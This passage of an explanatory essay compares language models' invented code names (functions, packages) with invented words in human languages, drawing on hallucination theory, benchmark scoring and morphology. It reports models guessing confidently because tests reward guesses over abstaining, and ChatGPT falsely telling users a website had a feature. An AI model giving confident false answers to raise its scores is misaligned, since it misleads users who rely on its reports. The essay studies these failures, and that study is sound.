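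The same things that make strings hard to judge therefore make them hard to write. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that recur throughout the training text, so a model can learn to reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?" But birthdays follow no pattern, so if somebody's birthday is missing from the training text, the model has no way of telling which of the 365 possible dates is correct.

Function names and Irish verbs are partly regular and partly arbitrary. A model can learn from any Python library that function names are usually in lower case with underscores, but no pattern determines that NumPy has `mean` and lacks `linear_regression`. Irish past-tense endings are regular, but they don't determine whether Irish speakers have made a verb from *sraith*. A model that had learned the patterns but not which names and words exist would invent well-formed ones. Many known inventions are well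 formed in this way. *LLM Ghostbusters* notes that invented package names are valid syntax and often follow normal naming conventions.

Training examples also don't show what people would never write. For example, even a million correct NumPy programs would not include a list of the functions that NumPy lacks. Gao and colleagues point out that fine-tuning on example answers gives a model no explicit signal about which tokens it must not produce.

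### Names that occur only once

Kalai and colleagues also estimate the minimum error rate for arbitrary facts. They build on a method for estimating how much a sample has missed, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953.

Suppose a text mentions Python packages 1,000 times, and 60 of those mentions are of names that occur only once. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next mention is of a new name ≈ 60 ÷ 1,000 = 6%

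If we pick one of the 1,000 mentions at random, there is a 6% chance that its name appears nowhere else in the text, so it would be new to someone who had read only the other 999. The next mention should therefore be new about 6% of the time.

The new names all belong to real packages, so this figure is not a rate of invention. Estimating that rate from it requires two assumptions. The first is that the model reproduces the statistics of the text, so that it gives names that are not in the text a total probability of about 6%. The second is that it cannot distinguish real unseen names from fakes. If only 100 of 10,000 plausible unseen names are real and the model gives them all equal probability, 99% of that 6% goes to fakes, so about 5.9% of the names it writes will be inventions.

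Either assumption can fail. A model that only repeated names from its training text would invent none, but it could never name a package missing from that text. If naming conventions helped a model recognise real packages, it would invent fewer names. A model could also invent more than 6%, for instance if it failed to retain names that occurred several times.

Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this for questions that each have one correct answer, chosen at random and unrelated to the others. "I don't know" also counts as valid. With at least 99% probability:

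error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them whose question is answered only once in the training data, and E is the smallest number of possible wrong answers to any question. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear only once, a pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. By contrast, nearly every country's capital appears many times, and models rarely get capitals wrong.

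The third term makes the bound useless for small samples. With 1,000 examples, that term is about 2.4, or 240 percentage points, so the theorem would guarantee nothing about the package example above. With a billion examples, it is about half a percentage point.

To apply the bound to names, we would need to know what share of all mentions are of names that occur only once. Karampatsis and colleagues found that a quarter of the distinct words in their Java collection occurred once, but the share of mentions would be much smaller because common words account for most of them. Nobody appears to have calculated this share for package names or Irish words and compared it with how often a model invents them. Kalai and colleagues cite an experiment by Miao and Kearns that largely confirmed the general relationship.

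### Rewards for guessing

Developers train models after pretraining partly to make them admit when they do not know something. Kalai and colleagues argue that most tests discourage such admissions. A typical test gives one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right therefore gains a tenth of a point on average by guessing, and nothing by abstaining. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, guessing would raise the model's average score only when its chance of being right was above 50%. With a three-point deduction, the threshold would be 75%.

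The researchers examined ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty and one gave a little. They also compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and only 20.8% incorrectly, and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini therefore ranks first by correct answers. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini did slightly better, answering 21.8% correctly against 20.2% for o4-mini.

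This comparison shows what the scores reward, but it doesn't show that they caused o4-mini to guess so often. OpenAI says in *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations".

Coding tests use the same scoring. SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 real software problems, gives credit only for a code change that passes its tests. A model that is unsure of a function's name therefore does better to try its best guess than to admit doubt. But an invented function usually fails the tests too, so an agent that can read the documentation does better to look the name up.

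Translation scores may reward near misses. Devine and colleagues, for example, scored Gaelic translations with a measure that counts matching character sequences. On such a measure, GPT-4o's invented Irish word *géanómóireacht* would get some credit because it resembles *géanómaíocht*, the real word for "genomics", whereas leaving the word out would get none. It is unclear whether developers have used scores like this to train models in Irish.

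Rewards for guessing cannot be the whole explanation. Mistral 7B wrote nonexistent Ukrainian words while continuing a text, a task with no question to answer or decline. In other experiments, the prompt ruled out abstaining. For example, Castilho and colleagues told the models to translate every word.

### Signals of familiarity inside models

A model can avoid guessing only if something inside it distinguishes familiar names from unfamiliar ones. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in two sizes of Gemma 2 and in Llama 3.1 8B. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, songs and cities. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. To find signals that differed between known and unknown names, they used sparse autoencoders, which split a model's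 internal activity into many separate signals.

Some signals were active almost only on known names and others almost only on unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, one signal for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan" and to "20 Angry Men", an altered film title. When the researchers strengthened this signal, the model refused nearly every question about unknown names and also one about a famous player. When they strengthened the signal for known names, the model made up facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to discuss. The effects were weaker in the two larger models.

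Kaplan, Oren and colleagues ran a similar test on words in *From Tokens to Words* (2024). They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 7B splits into several tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens among them. A simple classifier using only the model's internal state on the last token told words from nonwords 89% of the time. It tended to reject rare words, such as *Unitarianism*, and to accept nonwords that resembled real words, such as *nonwith*. A model's own inventions would probably be harder to detect than shuffled tokens, since the model assigned a high probability to each piece when generating it.

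Apparently no one has tried the same method on package or function names, but models' behaviour suggests that they register something similar. The models that Spracklen and colleagues tested could often reject package names they had invented themselves, and Jain and colleagues found that models were usually less confident about function calls they got wrong.

Models may invent names and words despite this signal because it comes too late. Both studies measured it on the last token of a name or word. For words of three or more tokens, Kaplan and colleagues' classifier scored only 61% on the token before the last, where chance is 50%. The signal that a name is unfamiliar may therefore appear only once the model has finished writing it. That would fit the chatbot that wrote *actorive* and then added that it was not an established term. But both studies tested how models read names and words,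 and writing them may work differently.

### Checking the theory against the cases

If the theory is right, models should seldom invent core syntax or common English words, and should invent more often when they need a rare function, a technical term or a word in a low-resource language.

The evidence is clearest for rare cloud functions, which GPT-4o got wrong far more often than common ones, frequently by inventing a name. Package names show a similar pattern across programming languages. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) tested eight models in four languages and found Rust and Ruby particularly difficult. These are the shares of package names that two versions of DeepSeek invented:

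| Model | Python | JavaScript | Ruby | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 35.6% | 30.0% | 40.8% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 12.6% | 10.2% | 24.4% | 44.8% |

Python and JavaScript have far more public code than Ruby and Rust, so the theory predicts this order. But npm, the JavaScript registry, is also much larger than the registries for Ruby and Rust, so a guessed JavaScript name is more likely to belong to a real package. The results in the table fit both explanations. In every family tested, larger models invented names less often, by 16 to 21 percentage points, but they all still invented some.

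Results from low-resource languages also fit the theory. After further training on Ukrainian and Arabic text, Mistral 7B produced far fewer nonexistent words. This is better evidence than a comparison between languages because it compares the same model before and after training. The steep rise from Vietnamese to Hitu in words missing from the dictionary also supports the theory, although a small language's dictionary probably lacks more real words.

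There is much less evidence for technical terms, only the Irish pilot test and anecdotes such as *actorive*. Reports of inventions among common English words and core syntax are rare, as the theory predicts, but there are no counts to confirm this.

Success on these predictions supports the theory only modestly, because almost any account of learning from examples would predict more mistakes on rare items. The theory also predicts a numerical link between the error rate and the share of facts seen once. This prediction is more distinctive, but it hasn't been tested for names and words.

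Churilov's five models shared 104 invented names, which would be very unlikely if they chose among plausible names at random. They must be following the same patterns or copying the same mistakes from their training text. Kalai and colleagues accept that models reproduce errors in training data, which is also how Google explained "basilar ganglia".

The theory also does not predict which wrong word a model will choose. GPT-4o Mini translated "blades" as *blaide* instead of *lanna*. A shortage of Irish text may explain why it missed *lanna*, but the form of *blaide* came from English. Most of the nouns Mini invented also broke the rules of Irish. A small model may learn even the regular patterns of a language poorly when there is little text in it.

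### Errors that tokens explain better

The merged Japanese characters are the clearest case that rare facts don't explain. A model that has seen the words for "insurance" and "guarantee" many times can still blend them into 保陼, because it writes some characters in pieces.

Kalai and colleagues include such errors in their theory. They call a model "poor" for a task if it represents the task badly or has not learned it well. Asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, the model DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. The model receives the word as a few tokens, not as letters. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before answering, spelled the word out and correctly counted one D. DeepSeek-V3 did not lack facts about spelling, and more text about the word might not have helped.

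In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) isolated the effect of splitting by taking English words that Llama 2 7B normally reads as single tokens and dividing each one into pieces in different ways. They measured how closely the model's internal state after reading the pieces matched its state after reading the whole word. For the fifth of words with the closest match, the model's most likely next token was the same as for the whole word 78% of the time. For the fifth with the poorest match, this fell to 24%.

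When *advanced* was split into *ad* + *vanced*, the model predicted sensible continuations such as "technology". When it was split into *advance* + *d*, the model predicted "raft" and "iet", as if the *d* were the start of *draft* or *diet*. Adding "raft" would produce *advancedraft*. Both splits tested the same model on the same word, so a lack of training text cannot explain the difference. However, the splits were artificial, and a model writing ordinary English would normally use the single token for *advanced*.

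Tokenization is therefore a separate cause, but probably a smaller one for most invented words, as the Ukrainian and Arabic experiment suggested. Models also invent package names in English-based code, for which tokenizers have plenty of suitable tokens.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that the theory can accommodate almost any result. Models are notorious for inventing references, even though most publications are mentioned many times on web pages, in CVs and in other papers, which should make them fairly safe from invention. Kalai and colleagues raise this case and reply that their result is only a lower limit, and that a neural network may store titles less reliably than a database. That is a fair defence of the theorem, but it also means that a high rate of invention among well-documented packages would not count against the theory, which makes it harder to test.

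Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, examine an earlier version of the theory by Kalai and Vempala. That version counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could produce it, and assumes that all statements missing from the training text are equally likely to be facts. This assumption is reasonable for birthdays but poor for inflected words. If a model knows an Irish verb but has never seen its past tense, the regular form is much more likely to be right than a random string. The 2025 theorem about writing and judging does not need this assumption. If a model can tell which unseen forms are likely to be valid, it makes fewer errors when judging, and the minimum error rate falls.

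Under the older assumptions, Das and Srivastava prove a stronger result. Any model that produces statements outside its training text will, with high probability, sometimes produce false ones, even if it is badly calibrated. More training text alone cannot prevent this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. They contrast this with a 2024 result by Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who showed, under different assumptions, that a program given only valid examples of a language can eventually generate new strings that are all valid. Kalai and colleagues explain that work in this second line has found a trade-off between avoiding invalid output and covering everything that is valid. For example, a model could avoid inventing package names by recommending only famous packages, but it would then miss many useful ones.

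The theory allows for AI systems that never invent anything. Kalai and colleagues describe one that answers a fixed list of questions from a database, does arithmetic with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know". It would make no false statements, but it would be badly calibrated as a model of text. The bound on errors applies to well-calibrated models, and the models people use have had further training that can make them less calibrated. Their rate of invention could therefore be well below the bound, or above it if training has encouraged them to guess.

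The theory as a whole also has limited experimental support. Vempala, in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, described the work as "entirely theoretical". The *Nature* version added an experiment, but it tests only the argument about scoring, not the one about pretraining. Four models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, answered the SimpleQA questions after reading how the test would score wrong answers and abstentions. They abstained more often when the penalty for errors was larger. But when a wrong answer lost three or nine points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

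## Where the comparison between code and human language fails

The theory of Kalai and colleagues sorts plausible strings into valid ones and errors. This is easy for the function names in a Python library, which are public and fixed, but nobody can do it for all the words of a human language. So even if a model invents a function and a word for the same reason, a gap in its training text, only the function is plainly an error.

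### Lists of functions and lists of words

The contents of a released version of a library do not change, and a programmer can look them up. In Python, for example, `dir(np)` lists the names in the installed version of NumPy.

English has no complete list of its words. According to Merriam-Webster's *There is no such thing as “the dictionary”*, no dictionary has ever contained them all, and none ever will. Editors leave out some obsolete words and many specialised ones, such as the names of chemical compounds. Merriam-Webster's *If a word is not in the dictionary* adds that the omitted words are as real as those included. Even a complete dictionary would be out of date as soon as it appeared, because people keep coining words.

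A programmer can usually settle whether a function or parameter exists by running the code, but no test settles so firmly whether a doubtful word exists. Even so, mistakes are not always easier to identify in code than in human language. Even an official list of a Python function's parameters may be incomplete, while English has only the articles *the*, *a* and *an*, and a model that made up another would be as plainly wrong as one that wrote `np.linear_regression`.

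### Possible words and actual words

Linguists have long had terms for words like *shraitheamar*, which follow the rules but which nobody uses. Halle's *Prolegomena to a Theory of Word Formation* (1973) separates a language's potential words from its actual ones with a three-part model. A list holds the roots and endings, and rules combine them into potential words. A filter then records the peculiarities of individual words and marks some as unusable. The words that pass are the actual words.

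For instance, the rules can add either *-al* or *-ation* to *arrive*, which gives *arrival* or *arrivation*. The sound, grammar and meaning of *arrivation* are all fine, but English speakers do not use it, so the filter keeps it out of sentences. The existence of *arrival* does not by itself rule out *arrivation*, since, as Halle points out, English has both *recital* and *recitation*.

Invented functions fit this model well, with Python's syntax and naming conventions as the rules and a library's contents as the filter.

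The comparison fails for new items. A function does not exist until somebody defines it, however regular its name. Whether a new word exists depends on the rule that formed it. In a footnote, Halle suggests that if speakers apply a rule freely, all the words it produces should count as actual unless the filter excludes them. Words formed by a rule that is no longer in free use, like the one that adds *-al*, should count as actual only if the filter includes them. Aronoff (1974), in *Word Structure*, similarly argued that a new word needs a place in the lexicon only if something about its form or meaning is unpredictable. A regular new noun in *-ness* can therefore be good English without appearing on any list.

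Aronoff and Lindsay (2014), in *Productivity, Blocking, and Lexicalization*, explain how the linguist Harald Baayen measures the rate at which new words with a given ending turn up:

P = n₁ ÷ N

N is the number of times words with the ending occur in a body of text, and n₁ is the number of those words that occur only once. If nouns in *-ness* occurred 10,000 times and 400 of them appeared only once, P would be 400/10,000, or 4%. The next noun in *-ness* would have about a 4% chance of being new to the text.

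The Good–Turing estimate for package names uses the same arithmetic as the measure for word endings. A high result for package names means that a model may have to guess at many of them, whereas a high result for an ending suggests that speakers keep making acceptable new words with it. The measure for endings is indirect, because a word that occurs once in a text may still be an old one. A model that avoided every noun in *-ness* missing from its training text would avoid some ordinary English words.

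Halle also offers a good reply to this. People mostly use words they have heard before, whereas most of their sentences are new, so an unfamiliar word in a model's English is a fair reason for suspicion. Even regular endings can produce words that don't exist. Halle notes that about 100 Russian verbs, including one for "conquer", lack the form that goes with "I" outside the past tense, although the rules would produce one. But Halle's examples come mainly from English and Russian, and speakers of a language with long words, such as Turkish, can hardly have heard every form they need.

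One objection to the distinction is that people cannot always tell which words actually exist. Booij (1987) answers that an unclear boundary does not make a distinction irrelevant. That seems right, since *arrival* and *arrivation* are easy to classify even if other words are not.

### Words that keep out their rivals

Some possible words seem to be missing because another word already has their meaning. Aronoff (1976), in *Word formation in generative grammar*, called this blocking and defined it as "the non-occurrence of one form due to the simple existence of another". English has *curiosity* because *curious* has no simpler noun, but *glory* blocks *gloriosity*. *Gloriousness* is still possible because, on Aronoff's account, only words that must be listed in the lexicon can block or be blocked, and fully regular words don't need to be listed.

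Blocking helps to explain what is wrong with most of the invented Irish words, such as *géanómóireacht*, since Irish already had *géanómaíocht* for "genomics". Aronoff's rule does not cover *actorive* and *agentive*, because it applies only to words with the same root. *Blocking effects* (Embick, Benz and Paparounas, 2021) describes a broader principle from the linguist Paul Kiparsky, under which any existing word can block a synonym, as *thief* blocks *stealer*. This principle would cover *actorive* if the word had a definite meaning.

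Later research has made blocking look less absolute. Aronoff and Lindsay observe that a blocked word may still occur with a different sense, as *excellency* survives beside *excellence* mainly in titles such as "Your Excellency". Embick and colleagues argue that anyone who came across *confusal* would assume it meant something other than *confusion*, just as the technical term *surprisal* differs from *surprise*. A reader of *actorive* might likewise look for a difference in meaning from *agentive* that the model's output never established.

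Some linguists deny that words block each other. In a theory that Embick developed with Alec Marantz, English grammar cannot produce *gloriosity*, because *-ity* attaches only to certain roots and to endings such as *-able*. An invented word can therefore follow the rules in one theory and break them in another, which is a further reason not to rely on precise figures for the share of invented Irish words that follow the rules.

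Code has no equivalent of blocking, in which an existing word keeps speakers from accepting a new one with the same meaning. NumPy accepts both `np.abs` and `np.absolute` for the same function, and its developers could add a third name. An invented function fails because nobody has defined it, whether or not another function does the same job.

Even so, the errors arise in a similar way. CodeLlama wrote the regular `getReact` where the project's developers had chosen `willReact`, and GPT-4o wrote *géanómóireacht* in place of the established Irish word. Aronoff and Lindsay mention that children and second-language learners may say *brang*, extending the pattern of *sing* and *sang* to *bring*. In each case, a speaker or model applied a learned pattern where the language or project had a different form. This similarity is probably the best argument for treating the two failures as one, although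 it doesn't explain what makes them errors.

### What happens after the mistake

Calling an invented function usually stops the program with an error. Willison (2025), in *Hallucinations in code are the least dangerous form of LLM mistakes*, argues that this makes invented code the least harmful kind of hallucination, because a programmer or an agent can give the error message back to the model and have it try again. Prose can't be tested by running it, so readers have to rely on judgement and fact-checking. Willison worries more about code that runs without an error but does the wrong thing.

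The main objection is that running a program does not run every line of it. Suppose a Python program calls an invented function only when the disk is full. It may pass every ordinary test and still crash when the disk fills up. Willison partly anticipates this by warning against trusting code that rarely runs. The objection is weaker for languages such as Rust and Java, whose compilers normally check all the function names in a program before it runs.

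Willison's argument also covers invented packages, but it is weaker there because slopsquatting causes no error message. Even harmless inventions can waste time. In Communications of the ACM's *Nonsense and Malicious Packages*, the computer scientist Michael Pradel points out that correcting a model's inventions can take a developer longer than writing the code by hand.

Willison thinks that programmers who give up on models after seeing an invented function have not learned to use them. Krycho, in *Yes, Hallucinations are the “Least Dangerous”—Exactly*, accepts Willison's ranking but replies that these programmers are right to lose confidence, because a model that gets such an easily checked detail wrong will also make subtler mistakes.

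Krycho is right to advise expecting subtler mistakes, but an invented function is a poor measure of how many there will be. In tests by Jain and colleagues, models' general programming skill made little difference to how often they got rare functions right.

A reader who comes across an invented word gets no error message. The word does no harm if its meaning is as easy to guess as that of *tendeann* ("tends"), but other invented words can cause misunderstandings, some of them serious, and the writer may never find out.

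These differences arise after the model has finished writing, so both mistakes may still have the same cause. Code that nobody runs is also much like prose, as `react-codeshift` was when people copied it from one repository to another. But the consequences usually differ, and anyone deciding how carefully to check a model's output needs to know them too.

### Checking and correcting

In code, a list of names or a test run can usually show whether a function exists. The invented name can also help find the right one. De-Hallucinator, a technique that Pradel developed with Aryaz Eghbali, searches a project for real functions with names like the invented one and adds them to the prompt before the model tries again. A similar search might lead from *géanómóireacht* to *géanómaíocht*, but not from *blaide* to *lanna*, the real Irish word for "blades", because the two are spelled too differently.

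It is harder to decide whether a word exists than whether a function does. A spelling checker that accepted only listed words would reject good new ones, while one that accepted every word the rules of word formation allow would accept *arrivation*. Checking a large dictionary does not settle the question either. The Oxford English Dictionary lists *excellentness* as obsolete, but Aronoff and Lindsay found about 10,000 Google results for it, roughly a quarter of them from fans of the film *Bill & Ted's Excellent Adventure*.

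The lexicographer Erin McKean (2007) argued that anything people use and understand as a word is a word. She used this test to defend *celebrification*, which then had 20,000 search results. Whether *actorive* passes this generous test depends on whose use counts. A chatbot used it repeatedly, but no community of speakers had agreed on what it meant.

Search results need interpretation as well. A reader asked the editors of The Chicago Manual of Style's *Usage and Grammar* about *Typomatic*, which a software writer had used for text that appears as the user types. The editors found the word in common use, and also as a trademark, but with a different meaning. A simple lookup would have succeeded, just as a search for `tabula` on PyPI succeeds even when the programmer needs `tabula-py`. The editors concluded that allowing the word was a matter of judgement.

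A word's frequency can also be a misleading sign of how widely people use it. Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books Corpus*, warn that the corpus in effect holds one copy of each book, however many people read it. A single prolific author can therefore noticeably add new phrases to it without having many readers. Language models now write more than any human author, so an invented word could appear on many websites without any speaker adopting it.

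Checks on code have some of the same faults, as the false alarms from registry lookups showed. Some checks on human language are also simple. If a client requires a translator to use only terms from an official database, software can look up each term, because the database is the complete list for that job. Where no such list exists, somebody has to judge whether a new word is acceptable.

### How an invention becomes real

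Developers can make an invented feature real by building it. Soundslice is a website that turns photographs of sheet music into music that users can play and edit. ChatGPT had been wrongly telling people that the site could also play ASCII tablature, a notation that uses ordinary keyboard characters to write guitar music. In 2025, people began uploading screenshots of ChatGPT conversations that contained this notation, about 5 to 10 a day for a month or two, according to an estimate in PC Gamer's *Gaslight-driven development*.

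In *Adding a feature because ChatGPT incorrectly thinks it exists*, Holovaty (2025) writes that the company then considered telling users to ignore ChatGPT, but decided to build the feature and mention it on the site. Holovaty, one of the developers, was happy to help users but uneasy about developing features in response to misinformation.

ChatGPT had made a false claim about a service, which is not quite the same as calling an invented function. The programmer Steve Yegge describes a closer match in a January 2026 passage that Willison quotes. Beads, a tool for coding agents, acquired more than 100 subcommands because Yegge watched what agents tried to do with it and added whatever they invented, until nearly every guess worked.

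Yegge calls this method "Desire Paths", a term for the tracks people wear across grass where there is no pavement. Merriam-Webster quotes the French writer François Fénelon, who used a similar image for new words in 1714. In his account, a few people try a word in conversation, others repeat it because it is fresh, and it becomes like a new footpath that soon carries more people than the old road. A defender of the single-failure view could use this similarity to argue that functions and words become real in the same way, through people or agents who act as if they already existed.

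A new word needs other people to adopt it, while a new function does not. Yegge could add a command by himself, and it worked from then on with a meaning fixed by its code. One person can coin a word but cannot make others use it. Merriam-Webster decides which words to include by studying how people use them. *How New Words Get Added To Dictionary.com* lists four criteria: widespread use, an agreed meaning, staying power and usefulness to a general audience. *Actorive* meets none of them so far, whereas Irish speakers adopted *zú* for "zoo", and a dictionary then recorded it.

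The two also differ in timing. A new word can succeed the first time somebody uses it, if the reader understands it, but anyone who followed ChatGPT's advice was disappointed until Soundslice built its importer.

### New words in small languages

Waiting for a word to become widely used is less practical in a small language, where a technical field may have only a handful of writers. Irish therefore has an official terminology committee, which can approve a term before many people use it. The committee is more like a library's developers than like Merriam-Webster, although speakers can still ignore its choices.

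Such bodies consider more than whether a word follows the rules. The international standard for terminology work, ISO 704, recommends terms that are transparent, short, consistent with related terms and easy to build on, and favours native expressions over borrowed ones. GPT-4o's *micririaltóir* ("microcontroller") is transparent but inconsistent with the existing use of *rialtóir* for a person. *Blaide* is a worse candidate because it borrows from English when Irish already has a word. A committee could still approve a word that a model invented if it met the committee's criteria.

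Many small languages have no such committee, so only their speakers decide whether a word is accepted. If few speakers write online, as with Greenlandic, there may be nobody to reject an invented word before others copy it.

### How well the pairs match

| Item in code | Nearest counterpart in human language | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|
| New variable that the program defines (`total_rainfall`) | New word that the writer defines | Well. Neither is an error. |
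| Invented library function (`np.linear_regression`) | Well-formed word that nobody uses (*shraitheamar*) | Well for the likely cause, but only the library has a complete list. |
| Real parameter on the wrong function (`suffixes` in `DataFrame`) | Real ending on the wrong root (*arrivation*) | Fairly well, though readers can still understand the word. |
| Function from another programming language (`push` on a Python list) | Foreign word with a local ending (*tendeann*) | Partly. Speakers often adopt foreign words. |
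| Function from an old version (`tf.Session`) | Obsolete word (*excellentness*) | Poorly. The function fails, but the word still makes sense. |
| Invented function in a private project (`getReact`) | Invented label in a linguist's project (PST.UW) | Well. The project decides what is valid. |
| Invented package (`react-codeshift`) | Invented technical term (*actorive*) | Poorly. Anyone can register a package, but a term needs other users or official approval. |
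| Syntax from another language (`x++` in Python) | Grammar from another language (an English ablative) | Well in principle, but there are no counts to compare. |
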